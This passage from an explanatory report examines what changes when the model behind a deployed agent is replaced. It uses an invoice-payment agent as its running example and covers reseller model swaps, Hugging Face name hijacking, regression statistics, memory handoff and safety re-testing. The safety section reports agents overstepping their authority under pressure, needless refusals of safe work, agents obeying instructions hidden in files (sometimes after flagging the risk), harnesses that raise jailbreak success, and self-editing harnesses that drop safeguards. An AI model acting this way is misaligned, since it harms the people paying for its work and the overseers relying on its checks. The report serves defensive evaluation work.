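Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular services. They used fingerprinting, which guesses a model's identity from its answers to chosen questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one ordered. Some of these look like fraud. Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, a much smaller open model. But in four of the 11 cases the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a cheating seller has no obvious reason to supply. The 46% therefore probably includes some mistakes by the method or the sellers. It also covers only three services, which the researchers picked, so it is weak evidence about the API market as a whole.

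The largest loss of accuracy came from a model that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, through Google's API. It averaged 37% through the three resellers, even though its fingerprint matched at all of them. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. All three resellers agreed with the official answers at almost exactly the same rate, so they may share a supplier or a setting.

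The model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In direct tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but only 3% on competition mathematics, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini. A buyer who checked only the science questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

A reseller may charge very low prices without swapping the model. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service called Poison Claude that charges 5–15% of the official price and sends requests through a pool of accounts that the buyer can't see. The service attributes its prices to bonus credits on those accounts. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation that found other sources of cheap access, including free trials, stolen credit cards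 and other companies' unprotected support bots. A request that passes through a support bot might reach the right model, but with another company's instructions attached.

A compromised gateway could do more damage than a dishonest reseller, because it carries all of the deployer's calls and could alter answers as well as models. The evidence on how often this happens is poor. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026) reports nine routers that inserted malware into agents' tool calls, but it also presents Zhang and colleagues' result for 24 endpoints as a claim about 45.83% of all providers, so its count of routers may be unreliable too.

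Deployers who run open-weight models themselves avoid resellers, but they still have to download the weights. On Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, a model's name combines its publisher's name and a title. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reports that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model under it. The paper also reports thousands of open-source code repositories that referred to names a stranger could claim.

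If a publisher deletes a model, the deployer's download fails, and somebody will probably notice. If the publisher first transfers the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so downloads keep working. If a stranger later registers the old name, the redirection stops, and the deployer receives the stranger's model without seeing any error.

Saraf and Balassiano showed that the problem also affected Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In demonstrations that did not attack real customers, they claimed abandoned names, and both platforms deployed the replacement models. This gave the researchers access to the environments that hosted the models. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment.

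Apps on the hub have a similar weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) recorded 5,069 deletions of Hugging Face apps in 30 days, out of roughly 939,000 apps. It found at least nine websites that still embedded a deleted app that an attacker could replace. Such websites still look rare compared with the thousands of repositories that refer to claimable model names.

### Models inside tools and products

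The invoice company may approve every model it calls and still depend on models it doesn't call directly, such as the one behind the contract server. A sub-agent, which takes over part of another agent's task, may also use its own model if a different team runs the sub-agent. The invoice agent receives only a summary or an answer, which doesn't have to include the model's name.

A supplier can change how an agent behaves without changing its model. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) reports that the three product changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 also reached the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A company that had built its invoice agent on the toolkit could have been affected, while one that called the API directly would not have been. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping*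 (2026) adds that each change affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule, so two customers might have described different faults.

Suppliers don't always give customers enough detail to know whether the model changed. During an outage of GPT-5.3-Codex on July 20, 2026, GitHub told users that it was automatically rerouting traffic but didn't say where. The traffic could have gone to another server running the same model or to a different model. A customer's tests might still have applied to the same model on another server, but not to a different model.

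The supplier may not know much about its model's origins either. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that it had flagged as vulnerable. Developers had fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 further models, and 1,239 hosted apps referred to at least one flagged model. The study also found references in 5,040 code repositories, but that number overstates the danger to running systems because the most referenced model, which appears in 350 of them, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

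Finally, an agent that can run code and reach the internet may send part of its work to an outside model without being told to. A list of approved models won't prevent this unless the company also controls which addresses the agent can reach.

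## How much does an agent's work change when its model is replaced?

Suppose the invoice company tries a new reviewer model on its 300 test invoices and the score rises from 90% to 92%. The new model may have fixed six of the old one's mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have fixed 20 and made 14 new ones. The average score is the same either way, so it can't show the number of regressions, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

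### Better on average, worse on some questions

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) counted regressions across OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 questions from public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench that test whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. Each model answered every question 50 times, for 135,000 answers in all. The three setups differed only in the model name, as when a deployer edits one line of configuration.

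They needed so many runs because a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Fifty attempts give a pass rate for each model on each question, and the two rates can then be compared. A question counts as reliably regressed if it meets two conditions:

- The pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points.
- The fall is too large to put down to chance. Xu and Wu use Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if both models were equally good at the question. Hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, so a further correction (Benjamini–Hochberg) limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%.

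For example, a question that drops from 48 correct answers out of 50 to 30 has reliably regressed. One that drops from 48 to 46 is "practically equivalent", because the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within 20 percentage points. One that drops from 48 to 40 is inconclusive, because the measured fall of 16 points is below the 20-point threshold but the true fall could be above it.

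They also used a permutation null to check how often the whole procedure raises a false alarm. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and classified the question again as if each group came from a different model. Any change found this way is due to chance. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, and the procedure flagged nothing in at least 95% of the repetitions.

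That rules out sampling luck as an explanation for most of the changes, but not a fault at the provider. Xu and Wu queried the models one after another between July 30 and August 13, 2026, so a serving problem in one of those weeks would look like a difference between models.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably improved | Questions reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
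| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The largest gain in the table is on Omni-MATH, where the average rose from 45.7% to 53.0%. Of the 100 problems, 17 reliably improved, 6 reliably regressed, 59 were practically equivalent and 18 were inconclusive. A company whose work resembled the six that regressed would have gotten worse results after the upgrade. Because six is a small count, the true regression rate for Omni-MATH problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

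Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of nine comparisons. All nine showed both improvements and regressions. The average rose in six of them, and a company that looked only at the average would have accepted all six upgrades, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions regressed.

These rates may be higher than a typical deployer would see, because Xu and Wu left out benchmarks on which the models almost always succeed or almost always fail, where results have little room to change. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, only 2 of 30 sampled questions had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models. Reading the total from a clean, typed invoice is probably more like MMLU-Pro than like olympiad mathematics.

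A company that runs each test once will have trouble detecting these changes. Xu and Wu report that single runs detected none of the 457 reliable changes they found, but their method guarantees this, because one answer per model can never pass Fisher's test. Their appendix gives a more useful result, based on drawing one answer at random from each model. In these draws, 175 comparisons went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions. The draws missed the other 115 reliable regressions.

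### When only the format is wrong

The drop in IFBench score from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on the scoring method. Strict scoring checks each answer exactly as the model gave it, while loose scoring cleans up some surface formatting and checks again. The score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring and by 0.04 points under loose scoring.

How much the loss matters depends on the harness. If the invoice harness releases money only when the reviewer's answer is exactly "approve", a model that puts the word in bold will hold up every payment. A harness that strips formatting first would be unaffected. This kind of regression is annoying but easy to repair, because an engineer can change the code without touching the model.

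Token use can change too, even when the score hardly changes. GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens per Omni-MATH problem as GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens per IFBench prompt than GPT-5.5.

### Predicting which questions will regress

If a deployer could tell in advance which requests the new model would get wrong, it could send those to a person or the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for such a warning sign in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly across five updates within the same model family, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 named the howler monkey.

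Some of the signals tested use one model, such as how confident the new model is in its answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring the difference in the probability they assign to the same answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while the comparisons helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single comparison.

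Even confidence works less well than it first seems to. Sheng and Lu paired MMLU-Pro questions that had regressed with ones that hadn't, and measured how often confidence ranked the regressed question as riskier. Guessing would give 50%. Confidence scored 82–85% when they included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, but those questions can't be identified in a live system. Without that restriction, the figure fell to 59–63%, probably because low confidence also marks questions that were too hard for both models, and a model can't regress on a question that its predecessor got wrong.

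Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. On one update, it caught 40% of the regressions in a set of school mathematics problems. But the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, and these losses can cancel the gain. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net improvement, which was 1.8 points on a coding benchmark of 164 problems, or about three problems. Computing the signals also requires access to a model's probabilities or internal state, which a hosted service may not offer.

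### What it costs to go back

A company that finds regressions after an upgrade may want to return to the old model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured the effects of both upgrading and reverting on a task similar to the invoice reviewer's. The model grades how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and a grade is correct if it matches a human assessor's. The prompt stayed the same and only the model version changed.

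Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of all judgements from right to wrong, and going back to Llama 3 did the same to 21.8%. Yu and colleagues describe the 21.8% as a share of Llama 3.1's correct judgements, but both figures fit their accuracy table only as shares of all judgements. Llama 3 was right about 23% of the time, so the upgrade lost more than a quarter of its correct judgements. Llama 3.1 was right about 39% of the time, so going back lost more than half of its correct judgements.

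Going back loses more judgements than the upgrade did (21.8% against 6.7%) only because the newer model is 15 points more accurate. When the newer model is less accurate, going back loses fewer judgements than the upgrade did. For example, the upgrade from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the judgements and accuracy fell by about 21 points, so going back would have lost only about 7%.

A different prompt reversed even this result. It has the model first rate how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions, and the grade comes from those ratings. With this prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy from 39% to 45% on one of the two sets of queries and by about one percentage point on the other. Two companies doing the same job with different prompts could therefore need opposite decisions about the same upgrade.

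Yu and colleagues also studied why judgements went wrong across successive versions of Gemini Flash. With the list of questions, 18% of the regressions had sound reasoning but a grade that contradicted it. An invoice reviewer that failed this way would write that the bank details don't match and then answer "approve". Gemini 3.8 Flash classified the failures, although it was one of the models under study, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand.

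### What single questions leave out

All of these studies test a model on one question or one judgement at a time. Such tests are easy to repeat, and they isolate the model's effect from the rest of the system. They are a reasonable guide to single-call roles, like the invoice extractor and reviewer, if the questions resemble the real work. They don't cover changes in how readily a model complies with harmful requests, which need separate tests.

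Fixed lists of test questions are a weaker guide to how a new planner will perform, because a planner makes many decisions in a row. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 90% of the time; at 97% per step, that falls to about 74%. The loss may be smaller in practice, since these figures assume that any mistake ruins the run and real agents recover from some mistakes. A planner's choices also affect what information it receives next, so two planners that start with the same invoice may soon receive different tool results. No fixed list can include every situation that a new planner will create.

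Tests on whole tasks come closer to measuring how an agent's work changes when its model is replaced. Xu and Wu cite an evaluation by the data company Toloka that ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on 711 business workflows, five times each. It found regressions on individual tasks.

Benchmark questions also start from scratch, whereas a new model put into a working agent often has to continue from the work the old model left.

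### Habits that pass from one model to the next

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose work continues over several sessions in *New Model, Old Habits*. They tested the agents on shopping, travel planning and web search. In the shopping test, the agent bought six products, one per session, that had to be compatible with one another and fit a single budget. One model handled roughly the first quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions, and another model then took over with the record of the earlier work.

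The model that took over tended to copy its predecessor's way of working. Choi and colleagues call this behaviour transfer, and define it as the new model's adoption of reasoning or action patterns from the history it inherits. To measure it, they pick a feature of behaviour, such as the number of words in a product search. Let $v_X$ be the average for the old model $X$ working from its own history, $v_Y$ the average for the new model $Y$ working from its own history, and $v_{X \to Y}$ the average for $Y$ when it inherits the history of $X$. The shift is then

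$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}.$$

A shift of 0 means the new model behaves as it normally would, and 1 means it behaves like the old one. For example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B normally used 3.8 words per search, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.2. When the small model took over from the large one, it used about 7.9 words per search, a shift of 0.94. When the large model took over from the small one, it used about 4.5, a shift of 0.85.

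More important habits changed too. The large model did arithmetic to track the budget in 32% of sessions when working from its own history, but in only about 15% after taking over from the small model. Similarly, a stronger invoice planner might skip the check for duplicates because its predecessor's record contains few examples of it.

Choi and colleagues compared three ways of handing over the history. The raw method passes on everything, including the old model's reasoning. Pruning removes the reasoning but keeps the actions, results and final answers. Summarising replaces each earlier session with a short account, always written by Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows the percentage of the remaining tasks that the new model completed, averaged over the three kinds of work.

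| Old model to new model | Raw history | Reasoning removed | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B (weak to strong) | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (weak to strong) | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B (strong to weak) | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B (strong to weak) | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

A stronger replacement model did best with summaries, which give it the facts with fewer bad examples, but it still did worse than it would have by handling every session itself. A weaker replacement did far better with the raw history, and its score roughly halved without its predecessor's reasoning.

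Part of this comes from the larger number of wrong purchases a weak model leaves behind, rather than from its habits. To allow for that, Choi and colleagues looked only at runs where the two histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The effects became smaller but mostly kept their direction. This doesn't prove that copied habits explain the rest, because two histories with the same outcomes can still contain different information.

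One exception was a small set of physics problems, where DeepSeek completed 52.7% of the remaining tasks with the weaker model's history and 44.9% with its own. It hit the answer-length limit more often with its own history, so the weaker model's history may have helped by giving it a terser example.

Choi and colleagues built a method called DASH for agents that switch back and forth between a stronger and a weaker model. When the stronger model takes over, DASH summarises the weaker model's sessions and keeps the stronger model's sessions word for word. When the weaker model takes over, DASH passes it the history unchanged. DASH did better than passing on the raw history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order. In 11 of the 16, it also did better than a simpler method that summarises everything when the stronger model takes over. The researchers ran each test once, so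 the smaller margins may be noise.

Switching models in the middle of a task seems to have similar effects. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models, with the stronger model taking over the weaker one's unfinished work. When given the full record of that work, the stronger model recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the two GPT models. If the weaker model alone would solve 40% of tasks and the stronger one 60%, a 47% recovery means solving about 49% after the switch. An escalation router like NVIDIA's makes this kind of switch whenever a cheap model gets stuck, so its deployer will probably get worse results after each switch than the stronger model usually produces.

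*The Handoff Tax* also found that dropping the weaker model's record helped the stronger model, and keeping the stronger model's record helped the weaker one. Choi and colleagues saw the same pattern with different models and tasks, which makes it more believable.

Deployers who use hosted models may have less choice about what to hand over, because the main Claude, GPT and Gemini services don't return their models' raw reasoning, according to Choi and colleagues. For a company that switches between these services, the column with the reasoning removed may be the closest guide. That column has the worst scores for a move to a weaker model.

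### Memory written by another model

An agent that runs for months also needs a memory outside the current conversation. The invoice agent might keep notes on each supplier, such as when it changed banks and who confirmed the change. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested what happens when a different model reads such a memory. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that the models couldn't already know them. A small Llama model and a small Qwen model each compressed the histories into notes, then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's.

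Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly with its own notes but only 33.9% with Llama's, a loss of 13.3 points. Llama improved by 9.9 points, from 37.6% with its own notes to 47.5% with Qwen's. The two changes average to a loss of only 1.7 points, so a company that looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that notes can safely move between models.

The problem was mostly that the notes left out evidence. In an earlier trial, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 65%. In a partial test, rewriting the notes in the new model's own style recovered nothing. If the old invoice model recorded that a supplier had changed banks but not that someone had confirmed the change by phone, a better model can't recover the missing fact from the notes.

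Changing the model barely affected a more rigid kind of memory, which stores each fact in a fixed form, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.11 points when the other model filled in the forms. But Goyal and Ray designed the forms around the facts in their test, and a real agent will come across facts that don't fit any field.

Memories that agents search by embedding have a different weakness, which is that a half-finished change of embedding model can go unnoticed. Goyal and Ray measured what happens when a company stops halfway through reprocessing its documents with a new model. Moving every record to a newer version of an embedding model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but moving half of them raised it by only 5.0. The system gave no error, because both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers and the search still returned results.

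The same problem affects experimental systems in which agents exchange their models' internal numbers instead of text. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with very small models in which replacing the sending model removed at least 90% of the benefit of communicating on mathematics problems, and all of it on a test of household tasks.

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the notes after a change of model, aiming for 90% of the accuracy the new model would have with its own fresh notes. Rewriting the old notes missed this target in all 48 histories. Rewriting them from the original history reached it in 34 of the 48 with Qwen, at a median cost of about $0.76 each, but in none with Llama, which hit its output limit every time. A deployer who wants to be able to repair the notes therefore has to keep the original records and check that the new model can process them. For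 the invoice agent, this means storing years of suppliers' bank details securely.

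## Does a safety evaluation still hold after the model changes?

When the invoice company replaces its reviewer model, it may already have the provider's safety tests of the new model and its own safety tests of the agent with the old one. The provider ran its tests outside the company's harness, so nobody has tested the new model inside that harness, which is the combination that will approve payments.

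This matters because safety depends on more than the model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) distinguishes model safety from agent safety. Tests of model safety examine a model's responses, for example to see whether it refuses to help with a harmful plan. Agent safety is a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment, so changing the model, harness or environment can change the result. The reviewer's environment includes the invoices, some of which fraudsters may have written.

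### One model in several harnesses

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured how much a harness can change a model's safety. They took four GPT models and five harnesses built for scientific work, and sent the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model alone and to the same model inside each harness. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that got a harmful answer. Their main measure is the difference the harness makes:

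$$\Delta ASR = ASR_{harness} - ASR_{base}.$$

Each request was sent three times and counted as a success if any answer was harmful. With plain requests, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% on its own and 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent, an increase of 70 percentage points. DrugAgent added 46 points with GPT-5.5, 18 with GPT-5.6 Luna and none with GPT-6 Luna. Another harness, STELLA, left the rate unchanged with two of the models and lowered it by two points with the other two.

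A model can show an increase of zero and still refuse less often. GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46% of the time on its own but only 9% inside DrugAgent. DrugAgent also made the other three models worse at science questions, so some of the harmless answers inside DrugAgent may have been failed attempts to help. A more capable model in the same harness might succeed.

The researchers also used an adaptive attack, which rewords a request based on the model's previous answers. The table shows the attack's success rate before and after an upgrade from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

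| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56% | 2% | −54 |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | +24 |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | −16 |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | −20 |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | −8 |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | −20 |

The upgrade helped much less in four of the harnesses than in the first row, and in CACTUS the attack worked more often after the upgrade. A deployer who saw only the first row would expect the upgrade to nearly eliminate the problem.

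These numbers are rough. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once per combination because of its cost. The plain-request figures are also higher because they count the best of three attempts. GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent reached 72% that way, but on average it gave a harmful answer 50% of the time. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, and no chemist checked whether they would work. The study covers one domain, so it doesn't show how much a payment harness would change a model's behaviour. But these problems can't easily explain a jump from 2% to 60%.

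Nobody yet knows which part of a harness causes the change. When Lee and colleagues switched off the tools or the memory in two of the harnesses, the adaptive attack's success rate changed by no more than six points. A deployer therefore can't predict from a harness's components whether the harness will weaken a new model's refusals.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) studied a danger closer to the invoice agent's. Each of its 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary task and hides a malicious instruction in a file, message or other material the agent reads while doing it. GLM-5.2 carried out the hidden instruction in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in the Nanobot harness. MiniMax M3 did so less often than GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw (31.2%) but more often in Nanobot (26.8%). A company using Nanobot could therefore pick the less safe model if it relied on a ranking made with OpenClaw.

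Noticing an attack didn't reliably stop it either. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 pointed out a security risk in 92.2% of runs. Since the attack succeeded in 54.7% of runs, the model must have flagged a risk and still carried out the attack in at least 46.9%. An invoice reviewer could likewise note that a change of bank details looks suspicious and then approve the payment. A test that searches the reviewer's answers for warnings would miss the approval.

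### Several models in one harness

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's setting fixed and changed the model. They generated 1,072 scenarios with simulated tools, in which another model plays a user who pushes the agent to overstep its authority. In one scenario, a summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, but the records show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. The agent reads the records and then, under deadline pressure, closes the permit anyway.

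Across 12 models, the agents acted unsafely in 47.1% of episodes on average. Exact rates for each model come from a smaller set of 224 episodes and ranged from 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Rates also differed between versions in the same family, from 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 45.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek's newer model had a rate of 58.9%, compared with 63.8% for the older one, a difference that could be chance in a set of that size.

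A safety evaluation may not hold for a replacement model, even one that does the job equally well. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2% of the ordinary tasks in the same harness, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 judged the episodes in ForesightSafety-SAGE. People who labelled a sample agreed with it 78% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but not by enough to explain a gap between 1% and 93%. The episodes also had at most four turns. When Jia and colleagues allowed ten turns in 180 of the scenarios, using a partly different set of models, the unsafe rate rose from 43% to 49%. A short test may therefore make a planner that works through long tasks look safer than it is.

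A new model can also be too cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted unsafely in only 3.6% of the 224 episodes, but in 25.9% it refused or stopped when it had a safe way to continue. GLM-5.1 acted unsafely more often (16.1%) but refused or stopped needlessly less often (8.9%). Safeguards fitted to the old model can add to the problem. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), which describes a way to fit safety rules to a particular model and job, warns that a harness strict enough for one model blocks too much with another. The invoice company therefore needs to test its new reviewer on legitimate but unusual invoices as well as fraudulent ones.

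### Safeguards that only the old model made redundant

Engineers often give an agent several instructions that guard against the same harm. If the model reliably follows one of them, deleting another has no visible effect and may look like harmless cleanup.

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied how this happens in agents that improve themselves. Such an agent keeps the same model throughout but proposes edits to its own harness. For each edit, software runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks. An acceptance gate then compares the results and keeps or rejects the edit.

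In their main experiment, an assistant keeps notes of login details, and some tasks contain a trap: the notes hold another user's working password, which the task never requires. The harness starts with four written safeguards:

- Each note names the owner of the login.
- The agent must compare a noted login with the requester's own before using it.
- After logging in, it must check whose account it has opened.
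- It must use only the requester's credentials.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, either of the first two safeguards was enough to keep misuse below 5%. Deleting one while the other remained was therefore "masked". So and colleagues call what such a deletion uses up the margin, which is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would let the harm through. For a set of safeguards $T$, with harm rate $h$ and a tolerated rate $\tau$ of 5%,

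$$m(T) = \min\{|T \setminus T'| : T' \subseteq T,\ h(T') > \tau\}.$$

The full set had a margin of 2. A gate that checks only outcomes can't measure this margin, which depends on what would happen if more safeguards failed. Even a gate that checks for harm will usually detect none. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four traps, and a masked deletion causes new harm in at most 5% of them, so the chance of detecting any is at most $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. At the measured rate, the chance was about 6%.

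They ran 411 improvement loops, and in most loops they proposed the deletions themselves to see which ones the gate accepted. The simplest gate kept any edit that increased the number of tasks solved. In the password experiment, it accepted 63% of masked deletions, mostly by luck, and the harness ended above the 5% limit in five of six loops.

A stricter gate also rejected any edit that caused new misuse in its batch. In one loop, it still accepted three deletions in a row, which left only one of the four safeguards, the instruction to compare logins. DeepSeek misused credentials in 1 of 40 runs with the final harness. When So and colleagues put a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, into the same harness, it misused them in 23 of 40. With all four safeguards in place, neither model misused credentials.

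Either of the first two safeguards was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owners' names, as its results in the final harnesses show.

| Safeguards left in the harness | Runs in which Qwen3-30B misused credentials |
|---|---|
| Owners' names and at least one other | 2 of 200 |
| Owners' names only | 9 of 40 |
| No owners' names | 89 of 200 |

More testing doesn't necessarily fix this. When the gate checked each new version with 120 runs on trap tasks, every final harness was safe with DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B still misused credentials in 21% of runs. If a safeguard slows the agent down, a larger batch of ordinary tasks can even make things worse, because the gate more reliably detects that deleting the safeguard helps. In a second simulated setting, a gate that required a statistically significant gain kept all six harnesses safe with batches of 20 tasks, but none with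 batches of 40.

A better method was to test the harness with each safeguard removed in turn and accept an edit only if every reduced version stayed safe. With this rule, misuse under Qwen3-30B fell to 4%. But in the second setting, where the safeguards used up the agent's limited steps, the rule lowered task success by 35 points.

The danger came from moving to a weaker model. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol misused credentials in at most 7.5% of runs as long as one safeguard remained. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, so it would not be a sensible choice for this job. The more realistic risk is that a router or fallback list switches to a cheap model that can do the work but relies on an instruction someone has removed. So and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens in real systems.

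GEPA, an existing optimiser, chose its own edits in three optimisation runs. It kept every credential rule word for word, but in two of the runs it rewrote the harness's notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 test runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. The numbers are small, but they show that checking whether the safety rules are still there isn't enough.

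Sometimes a model's default behavior hides the loss of a safety instruction. In a simulated shop, the researchers deleted the instruction to ask customers before changing their orders, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. An engineer at the invoice company might see the same result and delete "ask before paying a new account" to shorten the prompt. The company's tests would keep passing until it adopted a model that doesn't ask by default.

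### Does waiting for tests make the agent less safe?

A company could object that newer models are often safer, so each week of testing keeps it on the worse model for another week. The Gemini results support this, since an agent left on Gemini 2.5 Flash in those scenarios would act unsafely almost twice as often as one on Gemini 3 Flash. DrugAgent's rate of harmful answers to plain requests also fell with each newer GPT model, from 72% to 50%, then 28%, then 4%.

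But the average improvement doesn't predict what will happen in a company's own harness, as the CACTUS result shows. A company can also detect a large improvement quickly. If the true rates were 83.5% and 45.1%, running 40 scenarios with each model would reveal the difference about 97% of the time. Confirming an improvement as small as DeepSeek's would take roughly 1,500 scenarios per model, but delaying that upgrade sacrifices little safety. The company can write its scenarios before the new model comes out, so writing them need not add to the delay.

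The objection is strongest when the company knows that the old model is dangerous, for example because someone has found a way to make the reviewer approve forged invoices. The company could then reasonably switch after a short test and have a person check payments until the longer tests finish. A lower price or a better benchmark score doesn't justify switching that quickly.

### Which evidence carries over

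The company can reuse its test scenarios and its rules for scoring them. The old model's results are still a useful baseline for telling whether a failure is new. The provider's safety tests can help the company decide which models to try, and a bad result may be reason enough to reject one. Tests of a safeguard outside the model, such as code that blocks payments to unknown accounts, remain valid if neither the safeguard nor its inputs have changed.

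Results about the model's own choices don't carry over to a new model. The company has to retest whether the reviewer and any fallback model resist instructions hidden in invoices, stay within their authority under pressure and approve legitimate payments. It also needs to run the harness with individual safety instructions removed, because the new model may rely on a different instruction than the old one did. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the code that coordinates them changes. They also recommend testing the model alone for comparison. If it does well alone but badly in the agent, the company knows to check the harness for the fault before rejecting the model.

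## How does an evaluation gate decide whether a model may be used?

An evaluation gate is a checkpoint that keeps a model out of a role until it passes tests that the deployer chose in advance. A simple gate is a script that runs the tests, compares the scores with fixed limits and blocks the configuration change if any score falls short. Setting sensible limits and running enough tests to know whether a model meets them are harder than writing the script.

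### From proposal to release

Something has to trigger the gate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of regression tests and running it automatically whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates or document-ranking method changes, or after a major update to the documents. The invoice company should also run the tests when a provider announces a fix, because a fix like OpenAI's repair of image encoding leaves the model's name unchanged.

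When an engineer proposes a new reviewer, the proposal should name the model snapshot, role, harness version, reasoning settings and any fallback, since changing any of these could change the results.

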